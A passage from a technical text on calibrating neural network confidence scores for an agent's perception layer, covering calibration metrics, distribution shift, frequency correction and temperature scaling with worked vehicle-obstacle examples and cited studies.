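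P(yes) = total probability of "yes" tokens / (total probability of "yes" tokens + total probability of "no" tokens)

Models have separate tokens for variants such as "Yes", "yes" and "yes" after a space. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) distinguishes a readout that compares only two tokens from one that compares eight, because the smaller set can leave out the forms the model produces. An engineer who changes the set may therefore have to choose the thresholds again.

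*Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) forced Qwen3-VL-8B to answer 13,077 yes-or-no questions about common ground between two speakers who were discussing maps. With both maps shown, the model's average confidence was 0.91 and its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.17. The ECE was 0.09 when the true answer was "yes" and 0.40 when it was "no". Part of this difference comes from grouping the questions by their true answer. A model that always answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.9, and is right 90% of the time, is perfectly calibrated overall, yet it is wrong every time the true answer is "no". The difference still matters if the question is "Is the road clear?", because the true answer is "no" whenever there is an obstacle.

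In a study closer to driving, confidence was a poor guide even to which answers were more likely to be right. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) measured the correlation between confidence and correctness for three models. It ranged from 0.19 to 0.25 for Qwen and from 0.09 to 0.25 for LLaVA. For InternVL, it fell from 0.02 with the shortest scene history to −0.18 with the longest. When the correlation is negative, raising the confidence threshold tends to keep answers that are less likely to be right.

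In an extreme case, a network is about equally confident in its right and wrong answers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 open questions about photographs. The model's confidence was about 0.999 on every answer, but only 55.6% were right, so a confidence threshold would accept either all the answers or none. Erol cautions that the uniform scores may be partly due to the answers being short. A much smaller model, SmolVLM2-500M, was underconfident when describing photographs. Most of its scores were between 0.37 and 0.63, although a lenient test counted 92% of its descriptions as right.

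Models may be somewhat better calibrated on yes-or-no questions. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) tested recent open-source models on questions about medical images. All of them were overconfident, but less so when the question limited the possible answers. Larger models were no better. *When Seeing Is Not Enough* (2026), however, found that more accurate models had lower ECE, with a rank correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and ECE. Its models, which included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, stated their confidence in words and came from several companies, so they differed in more than size.

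Letting a model reason before it answers may not help either. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), reasoning usually made the answer's probability less reliable. On one set of mathematical questions with images, it raised the ECE of InternVL3-9B from 0.047 to 0.200. Reasoning did improve calibration in all sixteen comparisons when confidence was measured by how often repeated answers agreed. But a vehicle approaching an obstacle may not have time to run the model repeatedly.

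None of these tests included a question about a road, and their results vary too much for an engineer to assume that a new model is right 80% of the time when its score is 0.8.

### How a perfect average can hide a bad belief

Even a calibration error of zero does not make every belief reliable. Suppose a network chooses between "road" and "pedestrian" and makes 1,000 predictions, all with a confidence of 0.95:

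| Prediction | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "road" | 950 | 920 | 96.8% |
| "pedestrian" | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| all | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Accuracy over all predictions matches confidence, so the ECE is zero. But when the agent believes `pedestrian`, it is wrong 40% of the time. With the losses given earlier, stopping on this belief has an expected loss of 0.4, twice that of abstaining.

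The belief "road" is worse, despite its higher accuracy. Since the network has only two classes, each of its 30 wrong "road" predictions is a missed pedestrian, so it missed half of the 60 pedestrians in the images. If a missed pedestrian counts as a loss of 100, driving on has an expected loss of about 3.2, sixteen times that of abstaining.

ECE as defined above checks only the top prediction and pools the classes. *h-calibration* (2025) distinguishes this top-label level from two stricter ones. Class-wise calibration requires each class's score to match that class's frequency among images with that score. For example, 95% of images with a pedestrian score of 0.95 must contain a pedestrian. Canonical calibration applies to the whole list of scores at once. Of images scored 0.77 for obstacle, 0.17 for shadow and 0.06 for clear road, 77% must show an obstacle, 17% a shadow and 6% a clear road.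 This is hard to test with many classes because few images share the same list.

The example fails the class-wise test, but averaging can make the failure look small. For the class "pedestrian", the gap is 0.35 on the 50 images with a score of 0.95 and about 0.018 on the other 950, which have a score of 0.05. Weighting these gaps by the number of images gives a class-wise ECE of only 0.035, and averaging over many classes would give an even smaller number. To judge a belief, an engineer has to look separately at the images on which the perception layer asserts it.

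### Cutoff calibration error

The agent receives only which side of the threshold a score fell on, so the relevant frequencies are how often an obstacle is present when the score is at least 0.8 and how often one is present when the score is at most 0.002.

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, propose a measure that fits this use. Let Y be 1 if an image contains an obstacle and 0 if it does not, and let f(X) be the network's score for an obstacle. The cutoff calibration error is

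Δ = sup over all intervals I of | E[ (Y − f(X)) × 1{f(X) ∈ I} ] |

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the score lies in the interval and 0 otherwise. "Sup" means the largest value that any interval gives (or approaches). For scores of 0.8 and above, the value is the absolute difference between the number of obstacles among the images in that range and the sum of those images' scores, divided by the total number of images.

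Suppose a test set contains 100 images scored 0.85, of which 95 show an obstacle, and 100 scored 0.95, of which 85 do. The ECE is 0.10. The scores above 0.8 add up to 180, which is also the number of obstacles, so the error for that interval is zero. An agent with a cutoff of 0.8 receives a belief that is right 90% of the time, which matches the average score. The interval from 0.9 upwards has an error of 0.05, which is the largest of any interval and therefore the cutoff calibration error. Because this measure uses the worst interval, it still bounds the error if an engineer later moves the cutoff, or if a vehicle's cutoff for `clear` changes with its speed.

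Small errors in the scores can matter a lot near a cut. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, three quarters of the images contain an obstacle. The network gives each of these a score of 0.74 and each of the others 0.76. Scoring every image 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, and each score is within 0.01 of that. Yet with a cut at 0.75, the perception layer is wrong about every image. The cutoff calibration error is about 0.2, which reveals the problem, while a rival measure, the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated set of scores, is at most 0.01.

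Cutoff calibration error, Δ, also limits the harm from trusting the scores. Rossellini and colleagues consider a choice between two actions, with the losses from a false alarm and a miss scaled to add up to 1. If the agent sets its cutoff from these losses, its average loss is at most 2Δ higher than with the best monotone adjustment of the scores, meaning one that never reverses their order. For the vehicle, a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 100, so the losses have to be scaled back up by 101 and the limit becomes 202Δ. Even a cutoff calibration error of 0.001 then allows an excess loss of about 0.2, as much as the loss from abstaining.

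ECE gives a stronger guarantee, because it also covers adjustments that reverse the order of the scores, but in general nobody can estimate it reliably from a finite sample. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) give an example in which the scores are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. No two images share a score, so without bins each score can be compared only with its own outcome, 0 or 1. Every score then appears wrong by at least 1/3, however many images there are.

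The cutoff calibration error does not have this problem, because an interval can contain many images. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, an estimate from n images is within

(20 + √(2 ln(1/δ))) / √n

of the true value. At 95% confidence, this means about 50,000 images for a margin of 0.1 and 5 million for a margin of 0.01. The formula covers every interval and every possible distribution of data, so the actual error is probably much smaller. An engineer with one fixed cut can manage with far less data by counting mistakes, as with the 1,497 `clear` beliefs in the second section.

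Bairaktari and colleagues object that considering only monotone adjustments is arbitrary and weakens the guarantee. They propose another measure that covers all adjustments, as long as the user coarsens the scores before acting on them. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) offers another alternative. Bairaktari and colleagues' objection matters less for the vehicle, because the two thresholds of its perception layer already preserve the order of the scores.

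Cutoff calibration also understates the gap between confidence and accuracy for rare beliefs, because it divides by the number of all images. In the pedestrian example, the interval from 0.8 upwards contributes only 0.0175, because 5% of the images fall in it. Dividing by that 5% gives the actual gap, 0.35.

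## What happens to a fixed threshold when the inputs change?

Calibration holds only for inputs like those it was measured on. If an engineer sets thresholds of 0.8 and 0.002 using daytime images, the same thresholds apply in fog, in winter and in the next town. The proof about the agent still holds in those conditions, but a belief that passes the same threshold may be true much less often.

### How inputs can change

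Researchers classify distribution shift by what changes and what stays the same:

| Change | Example | What stays the same | Effect at a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance (covariate shift) | fog, night, a scratched lens | the right answer for each scene | Accuracy usually falls. If confidence falls too, the perception layer abstains more. If it doesn't, more beliefs are false. |
| Class frequencies (label shift) | a building site with debris on every road | what each class looks like | The same image produces the same belief, but a different share of these beliefs is true. |
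| New classes | a mattress, if training included none | the known classes | The whole softmax score goes to known classes, so a correct belief is a matter of luck. |

According to *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), reweighting old labelled data can correct for changed appearance if the same input still has the same right answer and the old data cover every kind of input seen in use. Correcting for changed class frequencies instead requires that each class still look the same. An engineer therefore has to find out what has changed before choosing a correction.

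### When obstacles become rarer or more common

Suppose the perception layer asserts `obstacle` on 90% of images that contain an obstacle and on 5% of those that don't. If only the frequency of obstacles changes, these two rates stay the same, but the reliability of the belief does not:

| Images with an obstacle | `obstacle` beliefs that are right | Obstacles for which the belief is missing |
|---|---|---|
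| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 11.5% | 70% | 10% |
| 1% | 15% | 10% |

The proof assumes that the agent believes `obstacle` whenever there is one. This assumption concerns the last column, so it is no less accurate when obstacles are rarer, but the vehicle then makes more unnecessary stops.

The scores can be corrected with Bayes' theorem. Let tᵢ be the share of class i in training and uᵢ its share in use. If the network is calibrated on its training data, its score pᵢ for an image x is proportional to P(x | i) × tᵢ, where P(x | i) is the probability that class i produces such an image. In use, the right probability is proportional to P(x | i) × uᵢ. Since P(x | i) has not changed, it is enough to multiply each score by uᵢ/tᵢ and rescale the results so that they sum to one:

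corrected pᵢ = pᵢ (uᵢ/tᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ (uⱼ/tⱼ)

With two classes, the calculation is easier in odds. Suppose half the training images contained an obstacle, but only 11.5% of the images the classifier sees in use do.

1. A score of 0.8 means odds of 0.8/0.2 = 4.
2. The odds of an obstacle before seeing the image were 1 in training and are now 0.115/0.885 = 0.13.
3. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.13 = 0.52.
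4. The corrected probability is 0.52/1.52, or about 0.34.

Stopping at a score of 0.8 now has an expected loss of 0.66, more than three times the loss from abstaining. The engineer would have to raise the upper cut to about 0.97 to keep its intended meaning.

The opposite change is more dangerous. If 1% of training images contained an obstacle and the vehicle moves to a building site where 20% do, a score of 0.002 corresponds to an obstacle probability of about 0.047. Driving on then has an expected loss of 4.7, nearly 24 times the loss from abstaining, but the perception layer still asserts `clear`.

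With three classes, the correction can change which class scores highest. If training was balanced and 5% of the images in use show an obstacle, 25% a shadow and 70% a clear road, the first image's scores of 0.77, 0.17 and 0.06 become 0.31, 0.35 and 0.34. Santillana points out that temperature scaling cannot reproduce this correction. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by the same number, which never changes their order. The correction can change the order because it adds a different number, ln(uᵢ/tᵢ), to each logit.

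Work on vision also supports moving the threshold. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that distribution shift makes a detector's logits systematically too high or too low, and corrects this by moving the decision boundary. But moving a threshold can reduce coverage. In *Available Guardrails* (2026), a classifier of written requests fell to a precision of 0.753 under the old policy when the share of requests outside its scope rose to 30%. Correcting for the exact new frequencies restored precision to 0.935 but reduced coverage to 0.455.

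An engineer rarely knows the new frequencies, but can estimate them without labelling new data by using a confusion matrix, which counts how often each true class received each prediction on labelled data. In the example above, if u is the share of images with an obstacle, the perception layer asserts `obstacle` on a fraction 0.9u + 0.05(1 − u) of all images. If it does so on 14.8% of recent images, u is (0.148 − 0.05)/0.85, or about 11.5%.

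### Blur, noise and cloud

When images look different, no such formula is available, because the network's scores can change in any direction. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of confidence under such changes. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five intensities to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs. Accuracy and calibration worsened as the distortion increased.

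The table gives the ECE over all these distorted versions. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile. The ensemble averages the scores of ten separately trained networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| With temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
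| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Good calibration on undistorted images did not usually carry over to distorted ones. If an overconfident network's accuracy were 0.288 below its score at a score of 0.8, an `obstacle` belief at that score would be right only about half the time. Ensembles did best, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but a vehicle would have to run all five on every frame.

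Ovadia and colleagues separately tested inputs from classes that were not in the training data. Networks trained on handwritten digits were mostly very confident when shown letters. In another test, classifiers trained on ten classes of bacteria received DNA sequences from these classes and from 60 others. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were right.

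Newer networks have the same problem. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, on satellite and aerial photographs. They left the encoders unchanged and trained only a final classification layer on clean images. Their average accuracy under simulated disturbances was:

| Images | Medium disturbance (3 of 5) | Strongest disturbance (5 of 5) |
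|---|---|---|
| Clean, for comparison | 84% | 84% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |
| Cloud | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |

Confidence did not fall nearly as far. On clean images, the average ECE was below 0.04, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images did not help. For the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE under medium cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after.

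Abstention also stopped working as the disturbance grew. On clean images, discarding the least confident 10% of predictions raised the accuracy of the rest, but this benefit shrank to nothing. Rabanser and Papernot likewise found that classifiers with an abstention option become confidently wrong as the shift grows. The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by choosing the encoder that is best calibrated on clean images. The disturbances were artificial, however, and training the whole network might change the results.

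A shift can also affect one belief more than another. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tests networks that find shadows in overhead images of a city they were not trained on. Most of the increase in error at a given coverage was on shadows, not background. In 59 of 63 cases, some confidence threshold still matched the quality achieved within a single city. All four exceptions were in Phoenix, the most distant city.

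When the inputs change, the old threshold may no longer be good, even if a good one exists. *SIEVES* (2026) sets a threshold on 3,695 answers to questions about images and applies it unchanged to five other datasets. The scores remained useful in many settings, but the results do not show that a fixed threshold keeps the error rate within a limit.

### Why confidence can grow with distance

A classifier should have low confidence on an input far from anything in its training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a common type, have high confidence on such inputs. A ReLU network is built from units that output max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

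The proof follows from the shape of this function:

1. As long as no unit switches between zero and passing its input on, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The units therefore divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, with one such function in each.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions with flat sides, αx eventually enters one region and stays there.
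3. In that region, each logit has the form αv + a, where v and a are fixed numbers for each class.
4. If one class has the largest v, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α. Softmax turns a growing lead into a confidence that approaches 1.

Suppose there are two classes and the lead is 0.5α. The confidence is 0.62 at α = 1, 0.92 at α = 5 and 0.99995 at α = 20. No threshold below 1 excludes all such inputs. Temperature scaling does not help, because it divides the lead by a fixed number, and a large enough α still passes the threshold.

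The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes' logits change in exactly the same way within a region. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition. The result depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues also prove that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only to inputs near stored examples, give all classes nearly equal scores far from the training data.

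The theorem does not directly apply to camera images, because pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, so α cannot grow forever. It shows that nothing in the architecture forces confidence down on unfamiliar inputs, but only a test can show whether a photograph of a mattress will get a score of 0.99.

### Attack families left out of training

Santillana thoroughly tested VX-One, the small network that classifies files and network traffic, on new classes. The traffic tests show how a threshold can fail, but they used numerical summaries of connections rather than images, so their error rates can't be used as estimates for a camera.

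VX-One has one output, called the gate, that scores whether an event is an attack, and another that classifies the attack by family. Santillana left one family at a time out of training and then tested the network on that family, covering nine families in the UNSW-NB15 traffic dataset and seven in CIC-IDS2017. The missing family was not among the possible answers, so the network should have abstained. The table shows how often it did, on average, at two thresholds for its largest family score.

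| Threshold | UNSW-NB15: abstains | UNSW-NB15: names a wrong attack family | CIC-IDS2017: abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 55.0% | about 0% |
| 0.99 | 97.3% | 0.7% | 17.8% |

On UNSW-NB15, an operator can choose a threshold that suits the situation, although the averages hide large differences between missing families. At a threshold of 0.5, VX-One abstained on 92% of events from one missing family and on under 3% of those from another. On CIC-IDS2017, no threshold worked because the largest score was typically at least 0.999 for five of the seven missing families. A rule based on the margin failed for the same reason.

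VX-One's mistakes on CIC-IDS2017 were also of the worse kind, because it labelled about 94.5% of the unfamiliar attacks as normal traffic. This corresponds to asserting `clear` for an unfamiliar obstacle. Yet the network was almost perfectly calibrated on the families it knew, with an ECE of at most 0.001, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would have had no reason to distrust its scores.

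The gate performed better than the output that names the family. For each of the nine missing families in UNSW-NB15, it scored a random attack higher than a random normal event with a probability of at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. In CIC-IDS2017, that probability fell to 0.43 for port scans, in which an attacker probes a computer for open connections. A single probe looks much like ordinary traffic, so a port scan can be recognized only from the pattern of probes over time.

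An "unknown" class worked well where the training data contained real examples of it. In the collection of computer files, one malware family had changed by the time of the test. VX-One recognised only 13% of that family's files but labelled 85% "unknown". Offering the option alone was not enough. When Santillana added "unknown" to the answers available to Jev, a commercial decision model not trained on this traffic, Jev chose it for only 0.35% of events.

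Retraining with examples of the missing family, labeled as belonging to no known family, raised abstention on UNSW-NB15 from 37.5% to 87.9%. Using random noise instead of real examples brought no improvement. On CIC-IDS2017, abstention stayed at zero, although the gate became much better at detecting the attacks. Most of these leave-one-out results come from a single training run, and two of the CIC-IDS2017 families had only one and five test events, respectively.

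### Why the frequency correction fails for new classes

Santillana also split CIC-IDS2017 by day, training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic. The ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40, and the other supervised methods he tested did about as badly. Recalibrating on recent traffic helped with a flood of requests meant to overload a server, but it hardly helped with the port scans that followed. Port scans were absent from training and made up 55.5% of the traffic in that part of the test.

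The frequency correction cannot deal with this, even though attacks had become more common. It multiplies each score by uᵢ/tᵢ, but for a class absent from training, tᵢ is zero and there is no score to multiply. Treating port scans as part of the known class "attack" does not help, because the correction is valid only if attacks still look as they did in training.

Estimating the new frequencies fails too. Santillana tried several estimators, and all of them put the share of attacks at 4% or less. The gate scored most port scans as normal, so the increase in attacks did not show up in its scores. Correcting the scores with these estimates changed the calibration error by at most 0.01.

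The same thing could happen on the road. Suppose 10% of images show familiar obstacles and another 20% show mattresses, which the perception layer reports as obstacles no more often than it does empty road. With the detection rates used earlier, it asserts `obstacle` on 0.9 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 13.5% of images. The formula turns this into an estimate of 10%, although 30% of the images contain an obstacle. If the training data had been balanced, the correction would then lower every obstacle score.

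### A certified threshold on shifted data

A threshold with a statistical guarantee might seem safer than one chosen from losses. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested this with language models that choose one of several listed answers to a text. The aim was to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%. Their procedure divides labelled data into two halves:

1. On the first half, train a score that predicts the risk of an error from signals such as the largest probability, the margin and the number of options.
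2. Choose candidate thresholds on the same half and order them from strictest to most permissive.
3. On the second half, test the thresholds in that order. For each one, calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at 90% confidence.
4. Stop at the first threshold whose bound is not below 10%, and use the last one that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

With 100 accepted answers, a threshold passes if at most five are wrong. The test uses the same binomial bound as Geifman and El-Yaniv, but testing the thresholds in a fixed order removes the need to divide the allowed failure probability among the tests. An unsafe threshold can be chosen only if the first unsafe one in the list passes its test, which has at most a 10% chance of happening.

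This guarantee covers only data like that used for certification. Saeed and colleagues therefore counted how often the error rate exceeded 10% in nine shifted settings, with three training runs each. The table gives the results and the average share of inputs answered for Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

| Rule | 0.6B: limit exceeded | 0.6B: answered | 4B: limit exceeded | 4B: answered |
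|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability, certified threshold | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Learned uncertainty score, certified threshold | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 4 of 27 | 33% | 6 of 27 | 60% |
| Stricter of two certified thresholds | 3 of 27 | 33% | 2 of 27 | 53% |

The last rule certifies one threshold on ordinary data and another on two deliberately different datasets, then applies the stricter one to every input. It exceeded the limit least often, but Saeed and colleagues found it only after analysing the results and say it needs confirmation. The 27 tests also share data, so they are not independent.

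The full system never exceeded a limit of 5%, but only because it answered almost nothing. In two of the settings, even the smaller model's most confident 5% of answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no useful threshold existed.

Saeed and colleagues also removed the right answer from the list of options, so any answer the system accepted was wrong. This resembles giving a classifier an input from a new class. The full system abstained on only 40% of these questions with the smaller model and 41% with the larger one, and the larger model's rate ranged from 14% to 72% across training runs.

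Changed class frequencies, by contrast, did not lower accuracy, and detectors based on confidence or on the input's distance from familiar data detected them in at most 1% of test streams. Counting the predicted labels detected a full change in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 decisions. A vehicle could count its beliefs in the same way, but it would need more than 36 frames because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene.

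The label count raised an alarm just as readily when the subject of the texts changed or new classes appeared, so its alarm is not enough to justify the frequency correction. The distance-based detector usually raised an alarm in those cases too. An engineer therefore has better grounds for the correction when only the label count raises an alarm.

Sometimes the inputs look the same but the right answer changes. Road crews might start covering deep holes with boards that look like the harmless boards in the training images. *Available Guardrails* finds this harder to repair than changed frequencies, because the inputs contain no sign of it. At a severity of 5%, new labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage, and at 10% the recalibrated system abstained on everything. Monitoring was also slow, and detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of cases.

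## What does recalibration change in the agent's beliefs?

When a network's scores do not match observed frequencies, an engineer can adjust the scores without retraining the network. The agent program and the thresholds of 0.8 and 0.002 stay as they are, but the same images now produce different beliefs.

### Fitting a temperature

The best-known method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for calibration in 2017. It works as follows:

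1. Collect labelled images that the network did not see in training, and record its logits for each.
2. Pick a number T, the temperature, and divide all the logits by it.
3. Apply softmax to the results and look up p, the probability given to each image's true class.
4. Add up −ln p over all the images. This sum grows quickly when the network gives a true class a very low probability.
5. Try other values of T and keep the one with the smallest sum.

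The search for the temperature T takes a fraction of a second. The perception layer then divides every image's logits by T before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 moves the scores closer together, and one below 1 moves them apart. Neither changes the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same.

Suppose the vehicle's network answers yes or no to "obstacle" and its logits are twice as large as they should be, so the right temperature is 2. Halving the logit means taking the square root of the odds. A raw score of 0.002 means odds of 1 to 499, which become about 1 to 22.3, so the true obstacle rate is about 4.3%, or about 43 of 1,000 held-out images with this score. For these 1,000 images, the sum in step 4 is 269 at T = 1, 177 at T = 2 and 208 at T = 3.

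### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, instead of one. It replaces the logit z of a yes-or-no classifier with az + b and then applies the sigmoid function. With a = 1/T and b = 0, it is the same as temperature scaling. Adding b shifts every logit by the same amount, so it can also correct for a change in how common obstacles are. In the earlier example, where obstacles appeared in half the training images but 11.5% of the images seen in use, b would be about −2.

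Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the raw score rises. Suppose equal numbers of held-out images have raw scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and 50%, 70% and 60% of them, respectively, contain an obstacle. The function can't drop from 70% to 60%, so the method merges the last two groups and gives both a calibrated score of 0.65.

If the lowest step of the isotonic regression covers 50 held-out images and none contains an obstacle, every image that falls on that step gets a score of zero, and the perception layer asserts `clear`. But with only 50 images, the true obstacle rate could still be as high as 5.8% at 95% confidence.

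Guo and colleagues compared the methods on several image collections. The table gives the ECE.

| Network and images | Before | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 5.0% |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 6.3% | 2.0% | 5.2% |
| ResNet, photographs of cars | 4.3% | 2.4% | 4.3% |

A more flexible method can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other, raised the ResNet's calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 25.5% because it had too many parameters to fit from the available images.

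### Which beliefs disappear

A temperature of 2 raises the raw score needed for `obstacle` from 0.8 to 0.941 and lowers the maximum raw score for `clear` from 0.002 to 0.000004. The table shows the effect on the agent with four plans, which slows down and looks again when it believes `obstacle_unknown`.

| Raw score | True chance of an obstacle | Belief before | Belief after | What the agent does now |
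|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.000004 | up to 0.2% | `clear` | `clear` | follows the path, if it believes `path` |
| 0.000004 to 0.002 | 0.2% to 4.3% | `clear` | `obstacle_unknown` | slows and looks again instead of driving on |
| 0.002 to 0.8 | 4.3% to 67% | `obstacle_unknown` | `obstacle_unknown` | slows and looks again, as before |
| 0.8 to 0.941 | 67% to 80% | `obstacle` | `obstacle_unknown` | slows and looks again instead of stopping |
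| 0.941 and above | 80% or more | `obstacle` | `obstacle` | stops |

The change to `clear` matters most. Before recalibration, the perception layer asserted `clear` at a raw score of 0.002, where the risk was 21 times the intended level. Because a missed obstacle has a loss of 100, driving on had an expected loss of 4.3 instead of the intended 0.2. The change to `obstacle` reduces expected loss much less. At a raw score of 0.8, one stop in three was unnecessary, so stopping had an expected loss of 0.33, compared with 0.2 for abstaining.

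Slowing down resolves some of the new abstentions. At walking pace the threshold for `clear` was 0.02, which corresponds to a raw score of about 0.0004. An image with a raw score of 0.0001 therefore gives `obstacle_unknown` at normal speed and `clear` at walking pace.

The same recalibration improves the scores of the simplified two-plan agent but makes its behaviour much more dangerous, because the agent drives on whenever it lacks the belief `obstacle`. It used to stop at raw scores between 0.8 and 0.941. It now drives on at those scores, although there is an obstacle in at least two thirds of these cases. An engineer should therefore check how the guards treat a missing belief before recalibrating.

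If the network is underconfident, as Hekler and colleagues found for several newer designs, the fitted temperature is below 1 and recalibration gives the agent more beliefs. With logits half as large as they should be, a raw score of 0.67 is high enough for the agent to believe `obstacle`, and 0.043 is low enough for it to believe `clear`. The vehicle then drives on more often, which is justified only if the temperature is right.

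Software that rounds scores to three decimals cannot apply a threshold of 0.000004, so the perception layer should work with logits. A single temperature also has to fit the whole range of scores, even though few held-out images may lie near this threshold.

### Moving the threshold instead

For a yes-or-no output, the engineer could have produced the same beliefs without touching the scores. If z is the logit and θ the threshold, then

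σ(z/T) ≥ θ exactly when z ≥ T × ln(θ/(1 − θ))

where σ is the sigmoid function. With T = 2 and θ = 0.8, the right side is 2 × 1.386 = 2.77, which is the logit of a raw score of 0.941. Dividing the logits by 2 and keeping the threshold at 0.8 therefore has exactly the same effect as keeping the logits and moving the threshold to 0.941.

Temperature scaling does not help such a network tell obstacles from shadows. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes that scaling never changes the decision and, with two options, never changes how inputs rank by score. If an image of a fallen branch and an image of an empty road both score 0.001, the agent forms the same belief from either image, both before and after scaling. Scaling is convenient for the engineer because one fitted number corrects every threshold at once, including those that depend on the vehicle's speed.

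Calibration alone is also not enough. If 11.5% of images contain an obstacle, a network that scores every image 0.115 is perfectly calibrated, but the agent never believes `obstacle` or `clear`. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* therefore judges recalibration mainly by log loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability given to the actual outcome, and by the Brier score, the average squared difference between score and outcome. A constant score does not do well on either measure merely because it matches the average.

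### When more than two classes change places

With three classes, temperature scaling can do more than move a threshold. The dark image, which shows a real obstacle, had scores of 0.11 for obstacle, 0.82 for shadow and 0.07 for clear road. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.22, 0.60 and 0.17. A perception layer that accepts the largest score only if it exceeds 0.8 gave the agent the belief "shadow" before recalibration, but now abstains.

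Temperature scaling can also reverse the order of two images. Take two images with these logits:

| Logits | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, −20 | 0.881 | 0.731 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.691 |

At a temperature of 2, a threshold of 0.7 accepts the upper image and rejects the lower one. No threshold on the raw scores can do this, because the lower image has the higher raw score (0.909, against 0.881 for the upper).

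The reason is the number of rivals. Rabanser and Papernot write the confidence as

1 / (1 + Σⱼ rⱼ^(1/T)), where rⱼ = exp(zⱼ − z_top)

and the sum runs over all classes except the top one. In the upper image, only one rival counts, since the logit of −20 contributes almost nothing. The lower image has two rivals, each further behind. Raising the temperature increases the contribution of both, and together they overtake the single rival at T = 1.44, where both images have a confidence of 0.8.

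Rabanser and Papernot expect such swaps to be rare, because two images have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. But once the temperature passes the point where their confidences are equal, the two images stay in their new order, so the number of pairs a given temperature reverses has to be measured.

### The gap to an ideal selective classifier

Rabanser and Papernot define the gap as the accuracy of their ideal classifier, which ranks every right prediction first, minus the real classifier's accuracy at the same coverage. They show that the gap is no larger than the sum of five terms:

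| Term | Example for the vehicle | What can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | an image too dark for anyone to tell a branch from a shadow | cleaner labels, but part of it always remains |
| Limits of the network | a network too small to learn the difference | a larger or better pretrained network |
| Ranking | a misread branch scores higher than a correctly read shadow | ensembles, or a score that uses the network's internal features |
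| Chance | too few test images | more test images |
| Training faults and distribution shift | fog | better training, and data from the new conditions |

The ranking term is the accuracy lost when the perception layer accepts images other than those most likely to be classified correctly. Suppose four predictions have a 95%, 90%, 70% and 60% chance of being right, and the layer accepts two of them. The best two are right 92.5% of the time on average. If the scores rank the 70% prediction above the 90% one, the accepted pair is right only 82.5% of the time, so the ranking term is 0.10.

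An adjustment that keeps the order of the scores accepts the same images at any given coverage, so it cannot reduce this loss. Temperature scaling can change the order when there are more than two classes, but in Rabanser and Papernot's experiments this made almost no difference. Rabanser's thesis, *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), gives the CIFAR-100 results, with the gap averaged over all levels of coverage.

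| Method | Small network: ECE | Small network: gap | Wide ResNet: ECE | Wide ResNet: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw softmax scores | 0.142 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.031 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.008 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.032 |
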